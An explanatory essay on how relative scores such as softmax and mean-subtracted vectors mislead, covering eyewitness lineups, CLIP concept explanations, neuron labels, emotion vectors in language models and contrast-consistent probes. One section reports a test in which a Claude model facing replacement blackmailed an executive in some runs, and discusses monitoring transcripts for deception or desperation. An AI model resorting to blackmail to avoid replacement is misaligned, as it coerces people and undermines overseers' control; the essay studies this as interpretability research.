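Statisticians can also criticize a hypothesis without having an alternative. To check a model, they work out what data it would normally produce and look for differences in the real data. George Box argued in 1980 that statisticians need this kind of criticism as well as Bayesian estimation, which takes the model for granted.

Under the hypothesis that had a posterior of 98%, six comes up a quarter of the time, so the probability of 12 or more sixes in 20 rolls is about 0.0009. That is low enough to show that something is wrong, even without a catch-all hypothesis. For more complicated models, statisticians simulate many new datasets from the fitted model and check whether some feature of the real data, such as its largest value, would be unusual among the simulated ones.

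Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, argue that in the most successful Bayesian work, researchers build a model, derive its consequences, check them and revise the model when it fails. The checking and revising fall outside Bayesian confirmation theory, which only redistributes probability among the candidate hypotheses. They also blame the opposite view for encouraging researchers to fit and compare models without checking them.

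A likelihoodist would reply that the test has a hidden rival hypothesis. Somebody chose to count sixes, presumably because they suspected a die that favours six. If they had only compared the number of ones with the number of twos, the die might have passed. The calculation also includes 13 sixes, 14 sixes and so on, which nobody observed. And a comparison can explain why the result looks so bad for the loaded die, since a die that lands on six half the time makes that result about 160 times as probable as the loaded die does.

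Deciding what to check takes some idea of what could go wrong, but a vague suspicion is enough, while a likelihood ratio needs a rival hypothesis precise enough to give the data a probability. The result of the check also stays the same if someone adds or removes other candidates, so it is absolute in the sense that matters here. The check's main limitation is that passing proves little. The hypothesis that a die lands on six 55% of the time and the hypothesis that it does so 65% of the time would both pass, though at most one can be true.

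### Taking the culprit out of the lineup

Psychologists have tested what people do when the right answer is missing. In a police lineup, a witness looks at a suspect among several "fillers", whom the police know to be innocent, and either picks someone or rejects the lineup. In an experiment that Gary Wells published in 1993, 200 people witnessed a staged crime. Some then saw six photographs including the culprit's, and others saw the same set with the culprit's photograph removed. All had been told that the culprit might not be there.

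| | Culprit | Next most popular face | Other four faces | No choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Culprit present | 54% | 13% | 12% | 21% |
| Culprit removed | | 38% | 30% | 32% |

If the 54% had picked the culprit because they recognized him, similar witnesses should have rejected the lineup when he was removed, and "no choice" should have risen to about 75%. It rose only to 32%. Most of the culprit's share went to innocent people instead, especially the one picked second most often when he was present. Wells attributed this to relative judgement, in which witnesses pick whoever looks most like the culprit compared with the others.

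The warning probably helped. In Roy Malpass and Patricia Devine's 1981 experiment, 78% of witnesses picked someone from a lineup without the culprit when they were led to expect him there and had no option to reject the lineup. When they were given a warning and that option, 33% did. Wells had also tried showing witnesses a lineup of only fillers before the real one. Those who rejected the first lineup were far less likely to pick an innocent person from the second.

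Another proposed remedy was to show the faces one at a time, so that witnesses would have to compare each with their memory. In a 1985 study by Rod Lindsay and Wells, this cut false identifications from 43% to 17%, while correct ones fell only from 58% to 50% (McAdoo and Gronlund, 2016, *Relative judgment theory and the mediation of facial recognition*).

Later experiments cast doubt on the explanation. *The Effect of Lineup Member Similarity on Recognition Accuracy* repeated the removal design with computer-drawn faces, taking its figures for complete lineups from an earlier group of participants. When all the faces were shown together, the extra choices of innocent faces after the removal equalled 106% of the original correct identifications. When the faces were shown one at a time, the figure was 84%, which was not a statistically significant difference. If showing faces one at a time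 forced people to make absolute judgements, far fewer choices should have shifted to innocent faces.

Witnesses also reject about half of all lineups. Gronlund and Benjamin (2018) point out in *The new science of eyewitness memory* that someone who always picked the best match would never reject a lineup, so witnesses must be applying some absolute standard. They favor an account in which a witness picks a face if its match to memory exceeds a threshold, which instructions can raise or lower. Such witnesses could also produce Wells's table, because if the threshold is low, the runner-up often exceeds it too and gets picked once the culprit is gone.

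*A multi-item signal detection theory model for eyewitness identification* describes a model that precisely distinguishes absolute from relative rules. An absolute rule uses the strength of the best match, and a relative rule uses the gap between the best match and the next best. The model can mix the two, but the mixture can rarely be determined from lineup data, because a change in the threshold can offset almost any change in the weights on the two rules.

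Smith, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Absolute-judgment models better predict eyewitness decision-making than do relative-judgment models*, looked for cases where relative and absolute rules predict different behaviour. When fillers look little like the culprit, one face can stand out more easily, so a relative rule predicts fewer rejections. An absolute rule predicts more, because fewer faces come close to the witness's memory. Witnesses correctly rejected lineups with dissimilar fillers more often and with greater confidence. They also rejected lineups more often when only the suspect resembled the culprit. But with the computer-drawn faces, participants had made more choices when the fillers were dissimilar, so the question isn't entirely settled.

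Confidence seems to depend partly on comparison. Smith and colleagues found that witnesses who picked the suspect were more confident when the other faces were poor matches. This was the one result that favoured the relative rule. Charman, Wells and Joy (2011) reported in *The Dud Effect* that adding very dissimilar fillers made witnesses more confident in their choice. In a softmax, by contrast, adding candidates lowers the probability of each existing one.

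The dispute is about how witnesses decide, and it does not change Wells's finding that two thirds of those who saw the lineup without the culprit picked an innocent person. But a wrong choice from an incomplete list is weak evidence that the candidates were scored relative to each other, because absolute scoring with a low threshold can lead to the same mistake. Similarly, replacing a softmax with separate scores would not help much if the threshold accepted every moderate match.

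### When comparison is enough

A relative score can justify belief in the highest-scoring candidate if the list of candidates is complete and there is independent reason to think so. Geneticists who know that a child inherited one of a parent's two copies of a gene can divide all the probability between the two copies, apart from a small allowance for mutation and laboratory error. Courts make the list complete by pairing a hypothesis with its negation. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025) gives the example of a jury deciding whether eyewitness evidence is more likely if the chef pulled the trigger or if someone else did. "Someone else" covers every other possibility, but the jury still has to judge how likely the evidence would be if someone else did it, and that depends on who else might have done it and how much they look like the chef.

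Completeness matters less when someone has to choose one of the options. If a patient must have one of two operations and they carry the same risks, the surgeon needs to know only which is more likely to work. If doing nothing is also an option, the surgeon needs Lipton's absolute estimate again. Users of a tool that explains a model's internal state usually need the absolute estimate too, because they could always decline to give an explanation.

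Ranking can also be enough when people can examine only a fixed number of cases. Reviewers who can read 50 transcripts a day can take the 50 most suspicious without setting a threshold. But this requires scores that are comparable across transcripts, and a softmax compares candidates within a single transcript. A transcript could rank first because "deception" beat a list of even worse matches. Even a perfect ranking will send reviewers 50 transcripts on a day when none of them contains anything wrong.

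## What happens when images and neurons are matched to a fixed list of concepts?

CLIP can score an image against any phrase, so researchers use it to explain images as well as to classify them. They write a list of concepts, such as "has feathers" or "made of metal", and score the image on each one by the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the image and the phrase. A concept bottleneck model then predicts the image's class from these scores, so a user who wonders why it chose "sparrow" can look at the concepts that scored highly.

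These scores are absolute in that none depends on the other concepts, but a high score still may not mean that the concept is in the picture. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, using images of monuments, birds and everyday objects. They chose concepts, mostly visible parts, that go with one class and never appear in another, and compared CLIP's average scores for these concepts on three groups of images. The scores appear to be cosines multiplied by 100.

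| | Right class, concept visible | Right class, concept not visible | Other class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monuments | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 |
| Birds | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 |
| Everyday objects | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 |

The images without the concept had the higher average in 50% of the comparisons for birds, which is no better than guessing, and in 40% for the other two collections. The scores do drop for the other class. So a high score for "dome" is evidence of the kind of building that has domes, but hardly any evidence that a dome is visible. The horse probes described earlier had the same weakness, and removing the softmax does not fix it.

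Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, went a step further and split each class score exactly into contributions from concepts. They multiply the image's vector by a matrix with one column per concept, which gives a concept score $c_{x,j}$ for each concept $j$. They do the same to the vector of each class label, which gives $c_{k,j}$ for class $k$. The class score is the sum of the products:

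$$\text{score}(x, k) = \sum_j c_{x,j} \, c_{k,j}$$

"Feathers" contributes a lot to "sparrow" if the image and the label both score highly on feathers. Ozdemir and colleagues call such explanations faithful by construction, which is fair, because the contributions add up to the score that decided the class. But if every class on the list is wrong, the method still explains the one that scored highest. The concepts won't help much in noticing this, since a language model generated them from the class names.

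The matrix starts as CLIP's own vectors for the concept phrases, and training balances keeping it close to those vectors against reproducing CLIP's softmax over the classes. The second aim is unaffected by the overall level of an image's class scores, because a softmax depends only on the differences between them. Giving this aim 100 times as much weight raised accuracy on familiar classes only from 67.5% to 68.0%, but brought unrelated concepts into the explanations.

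### Training on pairs

CLIP learned its cosines through a softmax. For each image in a training batch, it had to score the image's own caption above all the other captions in the batch, and likewise for each caption. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, replaced this contest with a separate yes/no question for every pair of image and caption. Their model, SigLIP, gives a pair with vectors $x$ and $y$ the probability

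$$p = \sigma(t \, (x \cdot y) + b)$$

where $x \cdot y$ is the cosine, $t$ is a multiplier like CLIP's and $b$ is a constant. The model learns both numbers. They start at 10 and −10, so an unrelated pair with a cosine of 0 begins with a probability of about 1 in 22,000. That is a sensible place to start, because in a batch of 32,000 pairs, each image has one caption of its own and 31,999 that belong to other images.

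SigLIP can therefore give every caption a low score, which CLIP's softmax cannot. The meaning of a low score depends on the negative examples, as it does for a yes/no probe. SigLIP's negatives are other images' captions, and Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that treating them all as mismatches is imperfect. If two photos in a batch show dogs, the caption "a dog" counts as wrong for one of them, so a correct but general label may well get a probability far below 0.5.

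Users often discard this information. According to *BiCLIP* (2026), people who classify images with SigLIP typically apply a softmax to its scores over the candidate classes. The softmax cancels $b$ and anything else that shifts all the scores equally. Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, applied a softmax because one of the procedures they tested builds a set of plausible labels by adding up probabilities, starting with the most probable label. SigLIP's separate scores have no fixed total, so without the softmax this procedure returned sets too large to be useful.

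The calibration of SigLIP's scores is less clear. In *Language as a Label*, Tang and Chandy Jacob (2025) compared SigLIP with two softmax-trained models, OpenCLIP and MetaCLIP 2, on 285 photos of people sitting, standing, or walking or running. They report that SigLIP's scores were flatter, with smaller gaps between the first and second choices. Adjusting a single temperature brought the other models' confidence closer to their accuracy but worked less well for SigLIP. Their explanation is that SigLIP's confidence reflects how well an image and a text match as a pair, because its training never scored the candidates against each other.

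The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Tang and Chandy Jacob give no calibration figures, and with the simplest prompts SigLIP got only 36.5% of the postures right, barely better than guessing, compared with 71.2% for OpenCLIP and 68.8% for MetaCLIP 2. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels, Zhai and colleagues' SigLIP picked the right one 73.4% of the time, so something in the posture set-up may explain the low score. Every image also showed one of the three postures, so the study couldn't test whether SigLIP's scores fall when nothing on the list fits, which is where its training should help. *Disentangling Algorithmic Bias from Archival Artifacts* (2026), an audit of models like CLIP on the Metropolitan Museum's collection, leaves SigLIP's calibration to future work.

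In the posture study, MetaCLIP 2's accuracy fell from 68.8% to 55.1% when prompts such as "a person seated on a chair" replaced the plain class names. The candidates in these tools are phrases, and two phrases for the same concept can get quite different scores.

### Heat maps that always have a bright spot

Many tools also show where in an image a concept appears. They calculate a score for each part of the image and display the scores as a heat map. The raw scores have no natural range, so a simple way to display them is to stretch each map between its own minimum and maximum:

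$$\hat{M} = \frac{M - \min M}{\max M - \min M}$$

The scaling sets the strongest spot in a map to 1, however weak it was, unless the whole map is flat. *Grad-ECLIP* (2025), a method for explaining CLIP, uses this scaling for one component, the similarity between each patch and a summary of the whole image.

*Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) takes the range from example images instead. A user supplies pictures that show the concept, and the method subtracts the network's average activation on random images from its average on these pictures. It uses the resulting concept vector to make a raw map for any new image. It also makes raw maps for the concept pictures and the random images. The typical high value in the concept pictures' maps becomes the upper bound, and the same statistic for the random images becomes the lower bound. The method sets values above the upper bound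 to 1 and values below the lower bound to 0.

Suppose three spots have the following raw scores in one image with the concept and one without it, and the bounds are 1 and 9 (the numbers are invented).

| | Concept present | Concept absent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw scores | 10, 4, 0 | 1, 0.4, 0 |
| Scaled by own minimum and maximum | 1, 0.4, 0 | 1, 0.4, 0 |
| Scaled by bounds from examples | 1, 0.38, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

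De Santis and colleagues measured the difference in a controlled experiment. They trained a network on pictures of cucumbers, taxis and zebras, and added a small coloured square with a letter to every picture (C for cucumbers, T for taxis and Z for zebras). Then they mapped each letter on 200 images that contained it and 200 that didn't. The overlap in the table measures how well the map matches the square's true position, where 1 is a perfect match.

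| | Overlap, C | Overlap, T | Average brightness without C | Average brightness without T |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bounds from examples | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Own minimum and maximum | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.441 | 0.267 |

When the letter was present, the two kinds of map were about equally good, though by another measure of error, scaling each map by itself was slightly better for C. When the letter was absent, scaling each map by itself still lit up the map. Tests using only images that contain the concept would therefore give no reason to prefer either method. De Santis and colleagues also calculated the bounds from plain averages. This made the maps less accurate, but their average brightness without the letter was still only 0.034 for C and 0.017 for T.

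The comparison excluded the Z because the network had barely learned it. The network labeled any picture without a C or a T as a zebra, whether or not the picture contained a Z, so its zebra output was not evidence of a zebra.

*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) sets the scale using positive examples only. It averages the network's activations over image segments that show the concept, finds the strongest response that this average produces, divides every map by that response and caps the result at 1. This makes maps comparable across images and keeps weak maps weak. But the method doesn't use images without the concept to set a lower bound, so background responses don't drop to zero. With a divisor of 9, the brightest spot in the invented image without the concept would be 0.11, which is harmless. If images without the concept typically reached half the divisor, their maps would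 peak at about 0.5, which would look like partial evidence for the concept.

A later step in ConEx also brings back a relative standard. To measure how much a concept matters to a prediction, the method blanks out the places where the concept's map exceeds the mean value. If this mean is taken over the same map, some places will exceed it whenever the map's values vary, even if the concept is absent.

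### Contributions that add up to one

Rescaling scores to a fixed total hides a poor match in much the same way. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (Murali Shankar, von der Malsburg and Padó, 2026) uses CLIP to predict where people look in a picture as they listen to a sentence about it. In a well-known 1999 experiment, people who heard "the boy will eat" started looking at a cake before the speaker mentioned one. After "the boy will move", they looked at several objects that a boy could move.

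To get predictions from CLIP, the researchers split the similarity between a sentence and a picture into contributions from each pair of word and image patch. These raw contributions add up to approximately the similarity, so a bad match has a low total. Some contributions are negative because the word and the patch clash. The researchers set the negative contributions to zero, divided the rest by their sum, and added up the results for each object. Here is how that could affect two sentences, again with invented numbers and with each object treated as a single patch.

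| | Cake | Ball | Train | Car | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fitting sentence, raw | 0.200 | 0.060 | 0.050 | −0.010 | 0.300 |
| Unrelated sentence, raw | 0.020 | 0.006 | 0.005 | −0.029 | 0.002 |
| Either sentence, rescaled | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0 | 1 |

The study used only sentences that fit their pictures. A relative measure suits its question, since listeners have to look somewhere. After rescaling, all four CLIP models analysed favoured the cake-like target more strongly after verbs like "eat" than after verbs like "move", as people do. The raw contributions showed no significant effect in any of the four. The rescaled map would be unreliable for deciding whether a sentence described the picture at all.

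Murali Shankar and colleagues found one failure that rescaling would tend to hide. They left out a fifth model after its maps showed negative contributions for the target object as soon as the verb began. Once negative values become zero, an object that clashes with the sentence looks the same as one unrelated to it.

### Naming a neuron

Researchers also match concepts to single neurons, to find out what each part of a network responds to. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) gives a general definition that covers many of the methods. Given a neuron's responses $f$ and a set of concepts $C$, they look for the concept with the highest similarity:

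$$c^* = \arg\max_{c \in C} \; \text{sim}(f, c)$$

Some concept on the list always ranks first, so if each neuron is simply named after its top-ranked concept, even neurons that respond to nothing a person would recognize get a name.

*Network Dissection* (2017) added a minimum score. It used images in which people had marked the regions showing each concept, and for each neuron it selected the 0.5% of image locations with the strongest responses. A concept's score is the area where these locations overlap the concept's regions, divided by the area covered by either. A neuron counts as a detector only if its highest-scoring concept scores above 0.04, and it is then labeled with that concept.

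The threshold of 0.04 is stricter than it looks, because the score uses only the 0.5% of locations where a neuron responds most strongly. If a concept fills 5% of the image area, a neuron whose strongest responses all fall inside it scores only 0.10, and one that responds at random scores about 0.005. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that nobody explained the threshold and that few neurons pass it, even though it looks very low. The bigger problem is that its strictness depends on how much of the image area a concept fills. A concept that fills more than an eighth of the area can't reach 0.04 at all.

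A neuron without a label may also have a clear meaning that isn't on the list. *Network Dissection* warns that a neuron matching a concept missing from the data will score badly. A follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), repeats the warning and keeps the same threshold.

Other safeguards are more relative than they look. *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning* (2025) first labels each neuron with its best-matching concept. To reduce spurious labels, it then keeps only the most similar neuron for each concept, but this would still keep the best of several poor matches. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) drops neurons whose similarity is too low, with a cut-off of about 0.17 for three models and apparently 0.21 for a fourth. An earlier user study put the limit of interpretability at 0.16. The cut-off seems to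 be each model's average similarity. If so, some neurons would pass even in a network where every match was bad.

A stricter approach is to test each label on new images. Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026) did this in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* for 64 neurons in a network that recognizes ten kinds of scene. For each neuron, they collected the images that activated it most and least, and a reasoning program searched a hierarchy of Wikipedia concepts for the description that best separated the two groups. They then used the description as a search term on Google Images and confirmed the label if the neuron fired on at least 80% of the results they tested. Only 32 of the 64 neurons passed, although the program had found a best match for all of them.

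But a neuron that fires on nearly everything would also pass. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) makes the same point about average activation, which can be high for a label even if the neuron responds strongly to many other things. It therefore adds a comparison with random images. Sen Sarma and colleagues also report how often each neuron fired on images for other labels. These are four of the 32 confirmed neurons.

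| Label | Fired on images of the label | Fired on other images | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dishwasher | 96% | 25% | 3.9 |
| Crosswalk | 81% | 23% | 3.5 |
| Snowy mountain | 95% | 53% | 1.8 |
| Fence | 99% | 78% | 1.3 |

The last column is a likelihood ratio, like the one for the two dice, where Royall's standard for strong evidence was 32. The firing of the "snowy mountain" neuron is slight evidence of a snowy mountain. If one image in ten showed a snowy mountain, about one in six of the images that made the neuron fire would show one. The "fence" neuron is close to useless as a fence detector, though both neurons are among the 29 confirmed neurons that also passed a test of statistical significance. How strongly a neuron fires can be much more informative than whether it fires. The median activation of the "snowy mountain" neuron was 5.99 on images of snowy mountains and 0.23 on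 the others.

In *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024) had already examined how a higher threshold helps. In an earlier network, a neuron labelled "central reservation" (the strip between the two sides of a motorway) fired on 85% of images without one. Its activation exceeded 20% of its maximum on 58% of these images, 40% of its maximum on 20% of them, and 60% of its maximum on 3%. A higher threshold presumably also misses more real central reservations. Combining neurons helped too. One "skyscraper" neuron fired on 99% of skyscraper images and 55% of others, while four neurons fired together on 81% of skyscraper images and 13% of others.

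Dalal and colleagues call the rate on other images the label's error margin, and propose telling users about it whenever a neuron fires. For a "buffet" neuron, the margin is 12.4%, meaning that 12.4% of images without a buffet activate it above 20% of its maximum. They take this to mean that at most about 12.4% of its detections are wrong, but that doesn't follow, because the share of wrong detections also depends on how common buffets are. If 100 out of 10,000 images showed a buffet and the neuron fired on all of them, it would also fire on about 1,225 of the rest, so 92% of its detections would be wrong.

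## What do concept vectors and contrast-pair probes measure?

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers who study language models usually look for concept vectors instead, like those behind the mood display. They often find one by taking the average activation on text that shows the concept and subtracting the average on some other text, so the meaning of the vector's scores depends on which other text they used.

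Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, built vectors for 171 emotions in Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each emotion, they had the model write 1,200 short stories, twelve on each of 100 topics, in which a character feels that emotion. They averaged the model's activations over these stories, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They then subtracted the average across all the emotions to get the emotion's vector. The vectors sometimes responded to things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, they ran the model on emotionally neutral text, found the main directions that together accounted for half the variation in its activations, and removed those directions from every vector.

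### Why some emotion always scores above zero

Let $m_e$ be the average activation for emotion $e$, and let $\bar{m}$ be the average over all 171 emotions. Before the neutral directions are removed, the emotion's vector is $v_e = m_e - \bar{m}$, and its score on an activation $x$ is

$$v_e \cdot x = m_e \cdot x - \frac{1}{171} \sum_j m_j \cdot x$$

This is the emotion's own match with the activation minus the average match of everything on the list, so it is a relative score even though it involves no softmax. Deviations from an average add up to zero, and therefore so do the scores:

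$$\sum_e v_e \cdot x = 0$$

Unless all 171 scores are zero, at least one is positive and at least one is negative. This holds for any activation, whether the input is a love letter or a tax form.

Removing the neutral directions does not change this. The removal is a linear operation $P$, so the cleaned vectors $P v_e$ add up to $P$ applied to zero, which is zero. Researchers may also rescale each vector to length one, so that a vector doesn't score higher just because it is long. The rescaled scores need not add up to zero, but they do if each is first multiplied by the vector's length before rescaling, $\ell_e$:

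$$\sum_e \ell_e \, (u_e \cdot x) = 0, \qquad u_e = \frac{P v_e}{\ell_e}$$

The lengths are all positive, so the scores still can't all have the same sign. Dividing by the activation's length, which turns the scores into cosines, doesn't change any signs either.

Comparing each emotion's score with its average over a large collection of text doesn't solve the problem. The averages are the scores of the average activation, so they also add up to zero, and so do the differences from them. At every token, some emotion must be above its average unless all of them are exactly at it.

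The argument is only about the signs of the scores, and the positive scores can be tiny. A score of −17 for one emotion could be balanced by 0.1 for each of the other 170. A tool that names the top emotion will always report a positive score, but one that requires a score well above zero can still report nothing. Instead of naming the top emotion, Sofroniew and colleagues mostly choose an emotion, such as desperation, and follow its score through a transcript.

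Their transcripts, however, are coloured on a relative scale. The strongest colours mark the 99th percentile of score magnitudes across the emotion vectors in the same transcript, so a transcript with only weak scores would still show some strong colours, as with the heat maps that were each stretched to their own maximum. To compare blackmail tests with one another, they used standard deviations from the average over more than 6,000 transcripts, which suits that purpose better.

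Subtracting the average also removes whatever all the stories have in common, which may include the presence of a character with strong feelings. If so, the vectors are good at distinguishing grief from rage but have lost some of the information that distinguishes either from indifference. A softmax similarly discards the overall level of the logits.

### The same emotion on two lists

Psychologists use "arousal" for how energetic a state is, from sleepy to frantic. Suppose activations had only one dimension, arousal, and the stories about calm averaged 2. The table shows the "calm" vector for two short lists, using invented numbers.

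| List and average activations | Mean of the list | "Calm" after subtraction | Score of a text with arousal 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calm 2, afraid 8, angry 8 | 6 | −4 | −20 |
| Calm 2, asleep 0, bored 1 | 1 | +1 | +5 |

The stories about calm are the same in both rows. With the first list, the vector points towards low arousal. With the second, it points towards high arousal, because calm people are livelier than sleeping ones. A frantic text would then get a higher score for "calm" than a quiet one.

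A list of 171 emotions is much less sensitive than this. Adding one more word would move the average by 1/172 of the distance between the new word and the old average. The overall composition of the list can still matter, and researchers have seen this with arousal. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, rebuilt the 171 vectors in Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google that had not been trained to act as an assistant. The direction of second-greatest variation among the vectors tracked human ratings of arousal, with a correlation of 0.67. With random subsets of 27 emotions, the median correlation fell to 0.43, and in two-thirds of the subsets arousal no longer matched that direction best. The direction that tracked pleasantness was much more stable.

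### Evidence that the vectors track emotions

Sofroniew and colleagues still have good evidence that the vectors represent emotions. They ran the model on large collections of documents and conversations unrelated to the stories, and the passages that scored highest for an emotion illustrated that emotion. This shows what a very high score means, but not what a moderate one means.

They also wrote twelve messages that suggest an emotion without naming it, such as one from a user whose dog died that morning. The matching vector generally scored high, but "loving" scored high on all twelve, including a message about a break-in. A positive score alone can't show whether the model was preparing a kind reply or the vector simply scores high on most messages. In another set of eight messages, the "loving" score rose substantially between the end of the user's message and the start of the reply.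 This is better evidence that the model was preparing a kind reply, because a constant offset would have raised both scores equally.

The test with doses of Tylenol, a painkiller, uses the same idea. A user says they feel great after taking some and asks for help getting more. When the dose changed from 1,000 mg to a life-threatening 8,000 mg, the score for "terrified" rose in the model's later layers, most sharply just before the reply. The two messages differ by one digit, so style and vocabulary can't explain the increase.

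The strongest evidence comes from steering, in which researchers add a vector to the model's activations and observe how its behaviour changes. In one test, the model plays an email assistant that learns it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of runs. The rate changed as follows when Sofroniew and colleagues added or subtracted a vector at 5% of the typical length of an activation.

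| Vector | Added | Subtracted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Desperate | 72% | 0% |
| Calm | 0% | 66% |

Some emotions had less straightforward effects. Adding "happy" and adding "sad" both reduced blackmail, and adding a lot of "angry" produced less blackmail than adding a little, apparently because the model exposed the affair to the whole company instead of using it as leverage. Still, the table would be hard to explain if the vectors had nothing to do with desperation and calm.

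Steering provides evidence for a vector's direction but little evidence about its scores, because adding the vector changes an activation in the same way wherever researchers set zero on the scale. To monitor for desperation, researchers need to know whether a particular score is high enough to indicate it, which requires a comparison with text that shows no desperation.

One of Sofroniew and colleagues' failures shows why that comparison matters. They trained a separate probe to identify which of 15 emotions a character had, even when the character was hiding it or talking about something else. The probe was right between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the situation, compared with 7% for guessing. But on ordinary documents its scores were very low, and its highest-scoring passages had little discernible emotional content. The researchers concluded that it had probably learned quirks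 of its training data. The accuracy test couldn't have revealed this, because one of the 15 emotions was always correct.

### The replications

Hollowell ran that kind of check on the main vectors, using 47,274 ordinary documents. For each emotion, the replication measured how far scores on that emotion's own stories were above scores on ordinary text, in standard deviations of the ordinary-text scores. The gap was at least 1.01 for all 171 emotions, and the median was 2.08. It was largest for distinctive states such as playful (3.86) and smallest for general distress such as troubled or upset, perhaps because mild distress is common in ordinary text.

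A gap of two standard deviations leaves a lot of overlap between the scores of the stories and those of ordinary text. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of the same width, a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary text would catch about 40% of the stories for an emotion with the median gap and 9% for the emotion with the smallest. The real figures may be worse, since Hollowell built the vectors from the same stories. But some of the ordinary text is emotional, so flagging it isn't always a mistake.

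Hollowell also looked at the token where each vector scored highest. For 90 of the 171 vectors, it was a number, a punctuation mark, a space or a word like "of". Random directions peaked on such tokens even more often, so the emotion vectors are somewhat selective for meaningful words. But when a top-scoring document contained the emotion's name, the peak fell on that word in only 9 of 148 cases. Eight of the ten vectors for joyful emotions peaked on the same digit, in a code that had replaced somebody's name. The passages around the peaks usually fit the emotion, so these vectors seem better at finding emotional passages than emotional tokens. Hollowell also cites an audit by Peiris, who is sceptical about what emotion probes track.

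A follow-up, Hollowell (2026), in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, shows how much of a score can come from a constant. Let $\mu$ be a model's average activation. Then

$$v_e \cdot x = v_e \cdot \mu + v_e \cdot (x - \mu)$$

The first term on the right is the same for every text, so it can make an emotion's score permanently high or low, and only the second term depends on the text.

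Hollowell compared three sizes of Gemma 2 before and after training to follow instructions, measuring the average cosine between each of 171 emotion vectors and the activations on 500 neutral dialogues. The averages were almost identical before and after training, with correlations above 0.99 at every size. When Hollowell subtracted each model's average activation before computing the cosines, the correlations were 0.83 for the smallest model, −0.12 for the middle one and 0.95 for the largest. Much of the original agreement had therefore come from the average activation.

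The −0.12 is less alarming than it looks. If the average activation came from the same dialogues, the deviations from it add up to zero, so dot products would have given averages of zero. Hollowell used cosines, which leave a small remainder because they divide each deviation by its length. In the middle-sized model, a few highly variable dimensions caused the disagreement. The result is therefore good evidence that raw scores contain a large constant, but weak evidence that training changed how the middle-sized model represents emotions.

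### A probe that has to take sides

The emotion vectors use human labels, because somebody asked for stories about each emotion. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to find out what a model treats as true without labels, since people may not know the answers themselves. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into a contrast pair. "Are cats mammals?" becomes one text that answers "Yes" and another that answers "No". A linear probe gives each text a probability of being true, $p^+$ for "Yes" and $p^-$ for "No", and training minimizes the sum of two losses:

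$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left[\,p^+ - (1 - p^-)\,\right]^2, \qquad L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{p^+, p^-\}^2$$

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 for every input, so the confidence loss is meant to prevent this.

| Probe's answer | $p^+$ | $p^-$ | Consistency | Confidence | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
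| "Yes" is true | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| "No" is true | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Neither is true | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If a probe gives both texts the same probability $p$, the total is $(2p - 1)^2 + p^2$, which is never less than 0.2. The total can be close to zero if the probe gives one text a probability near 1 and the other a probability near 0, regardless of which text gets the higher one. Training therefore pushes the probe to favor one text in every pair, including pairs about invented places like the city of Staakess. Burns and colleagues describe the confidence loss as imposing the law of the excluded middle, which holds that every statement is either true or false. This assumption is reasonable for the questions they used, which have clear answers.

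The final score, the average of $p^+$ and $1 - p^-$, loses some more information. It is 0.5 if the probe rejects both texts, accepts both, or gives each a probability of 0.5. Looking at the two probabilities separately would be a better way to detect a question without an answer.

The first two rows of the table have equal totals, so the losses also can't be used to tell a probe for truth from a probe for falsehood. In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues used whichever reading was more accurate.

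The position of the probe's boundary also depends on the dataset. The most obvious difference between the texts in a pair is that one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove it, Burns and colleagues subtracted the average activation of the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text's activation, and did the same for the "No" texts. Suppose that true texts sit at +1 along some direction and false ones at −1. If half the questions have the answer "yes", the average for the "Yes" texts is 0 and the subtraction changes nothing along that direction. If 90% do, the average is 0.8, and a true "Yes" text moves to +0.2. If all do, every "Yes" text moves to 0 and the difference between true and false disappears. Burns and colleagues prevented this by balancing their datasets, but someone without labels can't check the balance.

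In tests across ten datasets and five language models, the method averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Filling the prompt with wrong answers lowered one model's own accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the method's stayed above 80%.

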